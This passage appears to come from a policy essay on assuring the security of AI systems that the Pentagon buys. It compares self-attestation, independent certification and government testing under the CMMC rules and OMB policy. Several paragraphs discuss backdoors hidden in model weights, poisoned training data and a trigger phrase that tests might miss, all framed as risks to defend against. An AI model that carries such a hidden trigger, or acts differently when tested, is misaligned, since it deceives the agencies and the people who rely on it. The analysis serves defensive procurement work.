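| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Intended assessor | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year | No change |
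| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract, every three years | The contractor, plus selected government-led assessments |
| 3 | CUI that the most capable attackers are likely to seek | The same 110, plus 24 stricter ones | The Pentagon's own assessment center | Contracts no longer require certification |

At both levels still in use, the company must also affirm every year that it complies. A company at Level 2 can have some unmet requirements if it meets them within 180 days.

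The Pentagon was due to make outside assessments at Level 2 a general requirement on November 10, 2026, but it suspended that phase on July 13. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline.

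In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quoted experts as saying that the program needed thousands of assessors but had around 100. If each of those 100 completed one assessment a week, they could cover about 5,200 companies a year, or 15,600 in a three-year cycle.

The suspension may save companies less than the cost figures suggest. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. But the 110 requirements still apply, so a company that follows them still has to pay for secure computers, staff and monitoring, and saves only the cost of the outside assessment.

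A task force had 60 days to review the program. By September 9, it had received more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). Davies said more than half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform. The assessors asked how anyone would now prove that contractors follow federal policy, a problem Davies acknowledged the department still had to solve. By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

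Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the program's standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, the private organization that accredits the assessors, supports cutting duplicate paperwork but considers a market of private assessors the opposite of bureaucracy. It has an interest in keeping that market, but the assessors' question about proof is still a good one.

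### What CMMC leaves out for AI

CMMC assesses whether a contractor protects the government's information, and section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to protect the AI system it buys. The housing contractor could keep every family's records safe and meet all 110 requirements, but still deliver a chatbot with a backdoor in its weights.

Davies has criticized CMMC for a similar gap in manufacturing. CMMC covers the data a factory holds, but Davies said it contains nothing on making the production line resilient to attack. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the production line is its training data, its build machines and the people who can change the weights. CMMC would protect these only where they share systems with government information.

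The existing cybersecurity requirements would be easier to extend to the theft of models than to the poisoning of their training data. If the Pentagon designated a model's weights as controlled unclassified information (CUI), the rules on passwords, access and encryption would apply to them immediately. Those rules would do nothing about 250 poisoned web pages that the developer had collected before training. An AI extension of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would therefore need requirements on where data and models come from, and a test of the delivered model's behavior.

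It also has to work for companies that never receive CUI. A developer might sell the Pentagon a finished model and never see the information that soldiers later type into it. Under CMMC as it stands, that company could need little more than Level 1, even though its model might be the most important component in the system.

### The end of government-wide self-attestation

Civilian agencies had a simpler system until January 2026. A 2022 policy from the White House budget office (OMB) required them to obtain signed statements from software producers confirming that the producers followed NIST's guidance on secure development. The June 2025 order that removed plans for machine-readable attestations did not change this requirement.

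OMB ended the old process on January 23, 2026, with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). OMB director Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it had distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware.

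Agencies still have to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and decide how to check both. They may keep using the old form or require an SBOM in a contract. According to the memorandum, an SBOM for a cloud service should describe the running system. This is useful because a list made from a test system might have missed the version of LiteLLM that a chatbot was using on March 24. Kovacs notes in *White House Scraps 'Burdensome' Software Security Rules* that the memorandum also encourages a hardware bill of materials, a similar list for physical parts.

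Vought's complaint about hardware is fair, since a signed statement about software development doesn't cover a graphics card's memory or a stolen attestation key. But OMB could have added hardware to the policy without dropping software. The memorandum gives no figures for the burden of the old form or its effect on security.

One argument for keeping a common form is that it reduces that burden. A company that sells to 20 agencies could previously sign one form, but now it may receive 20 different questionnaires, or none. Inside Government Contracts, a blog of the law firm Covington, described it as uncertain whether and how quickly agencies would develop their own processes. A large agency can employ specialists to do this, but the housing agency may have one security officer, who would probably copy another agency's form or skip the question. The common form also gave every agency a signed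 promise that it could use against a supplier that lied.

OMB dropped mandatory self-attestation because it put compliance ahead of security. Six months later, the Pentagon made a similar complaint about CMMC, suspended certification and relied mainly on self-assessment instead. The two policies are consistent only if a contractor that scores itself against 110 specific requirements gives better evidence of its security than one that signs a general form. That is plausible, but recent surveys of contractors cast doubt on it.

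### Comparing three kinds of evidence

The table compares the options for the military housing chatbot.

| | Self-attestation | Independent certification | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The contractor's signed account of its own practices | An outsider's check of records, staff and systems | Results from the delivered model and the system around it |
| Cost | Low for the government, moderate for a careful contractor | High for small contractors, with possible waits | High for the government, which needs specialists and computers |
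| Typical failure | The contractor is mistaken or lies | The assessor misses something, or the system changes afterward | The tests omit the trigger or a dangerous situation |

Self-attestation relies on the person who knows the most about the system and also has the most to gain from a favorable answer. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubted their self-assessment scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar pattern in two August surveys. The surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products and services to these contractors and so have a reason to emphasize the problem. Still, contractors have little reason to say in a survey that their official scores may be wrong unless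 they have doubts.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's losses. This threat works only if there is a real chance of getting caught. If a contractor saves S by ignoring a requirement, loses F when caught, and faces a probability p that someone checks and finds out, cheating does not pay when

pF > S

If, for example, ignoring the requirements saves a contractor $200,000 and getting caught costs it $2 million, the Pentagon would need to catch more than one cheating contractor in ten to make cheating unprofitable on average. Selected government-led assessments could deter cheating at much lower cost than certifying everyone, provided the Pentagon did enough of them. They would not deter honest mistakes. A developer that had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents could truthfully sign a statement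 that it followed every required practice.

Independent certification reduces the temptation to inflate security scores but does not remove it, because contractors choose and pay their CMMC assessors, and an assessor known to be strict may lose customers. Assessors can also lack competence. For example, the accredited laboratory that examined Juniper's devices certified a random number generator that never ran.

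Davies's main complaint is that a certificate describes one moment: "Compliance doesn't equal security." For AI software, a certificate can go out of date quickly. A Level 2 assessment is valid for three years, but the attackers who compromised LiteLLM published two malicious versions within 13 minutes. Certification is better suited to practices that change slowly, such as keeping publishing credentials away from a security scanner or requiring two people to be present when anyone opens a server.

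**Government testing** is the only one of the three that necessarily examines the model. Section 1533 provides for it by creating a Pentagon team to assess AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team's work includes developing performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, recommends comparing test results with failure rates that officials set in advance. Otherwise, an office that wants a model quickly could decide after testing that whatever the model scored was acceptable.

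If the housing chatbot answered 299 typical test questions without wrongly turning anyone away, officials could rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, a wrongful refusal rate of 1% or more on such questions. They would still know almost nothing about its answers to questions that mention seven gray herons. The contractor could also replace the model the next day, so the results should apply only to files whose hashes match those of the tested model.

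The Pentagon could use different methods for different requirements. It could accept a contractor's statement about who labeled the training data, have an outsider inspect the controls on the build machines, and run its own tests on the delivered model after every update. This would require fewer outside assessments than full certification and would use the government's testers where their evidence is hardest to replace.

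### Excluding suppliers and presuming conformity

A buyer can avoid some of this work by refusing suppliers it distrusts. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its funder, High Flyer, but allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The Congressional Research Service describes the ban as covering all AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whereas Kraus reads the law as telling the secretary only to consider restrictions on other companies from such countries. A ban is quick and requires no testing of models, but it doesn't stop an attacker from compromising a permitted supplier, as happened to LiteLLM. It also depends on knowing where a model came from, and a contractor may not know that a renamed open model began as one of DeepSeek's. Another law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary exclude suppliers from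 certain sensitive purchases because of the risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the American company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. The dispute did not begin with the discovery of an altered model, so other buyers could learn little from the designation alone about the integrity of Anthropic's products.

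The European Union gives companies a reason to follow a standard without making it compulsory. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against data poisoning and tampered pretrained components where relevant. European standards bodies write "harmonized" standards for these requirements, and the European Commission publishes references to the ones it accepts. A system that meets an accepted standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as satisfying the parts of Article 15 the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A company can use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the law. That option avoids one of the problems with Dual_EC_DRBG, where suppliers that chose safer points lost their federal validation. If a standard is weak, though, companies that meet it still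 get the presumption and have little legal incentive to do more. There may also be no outside check, because the AI Act lets companies assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves. The Pentagon could use the same method for section 1513 by presuming that a contractor following NIST's finished overlay had met the framework's requirements, but it should withdraw that presumption if a test of the delivered model finds a backdoor.
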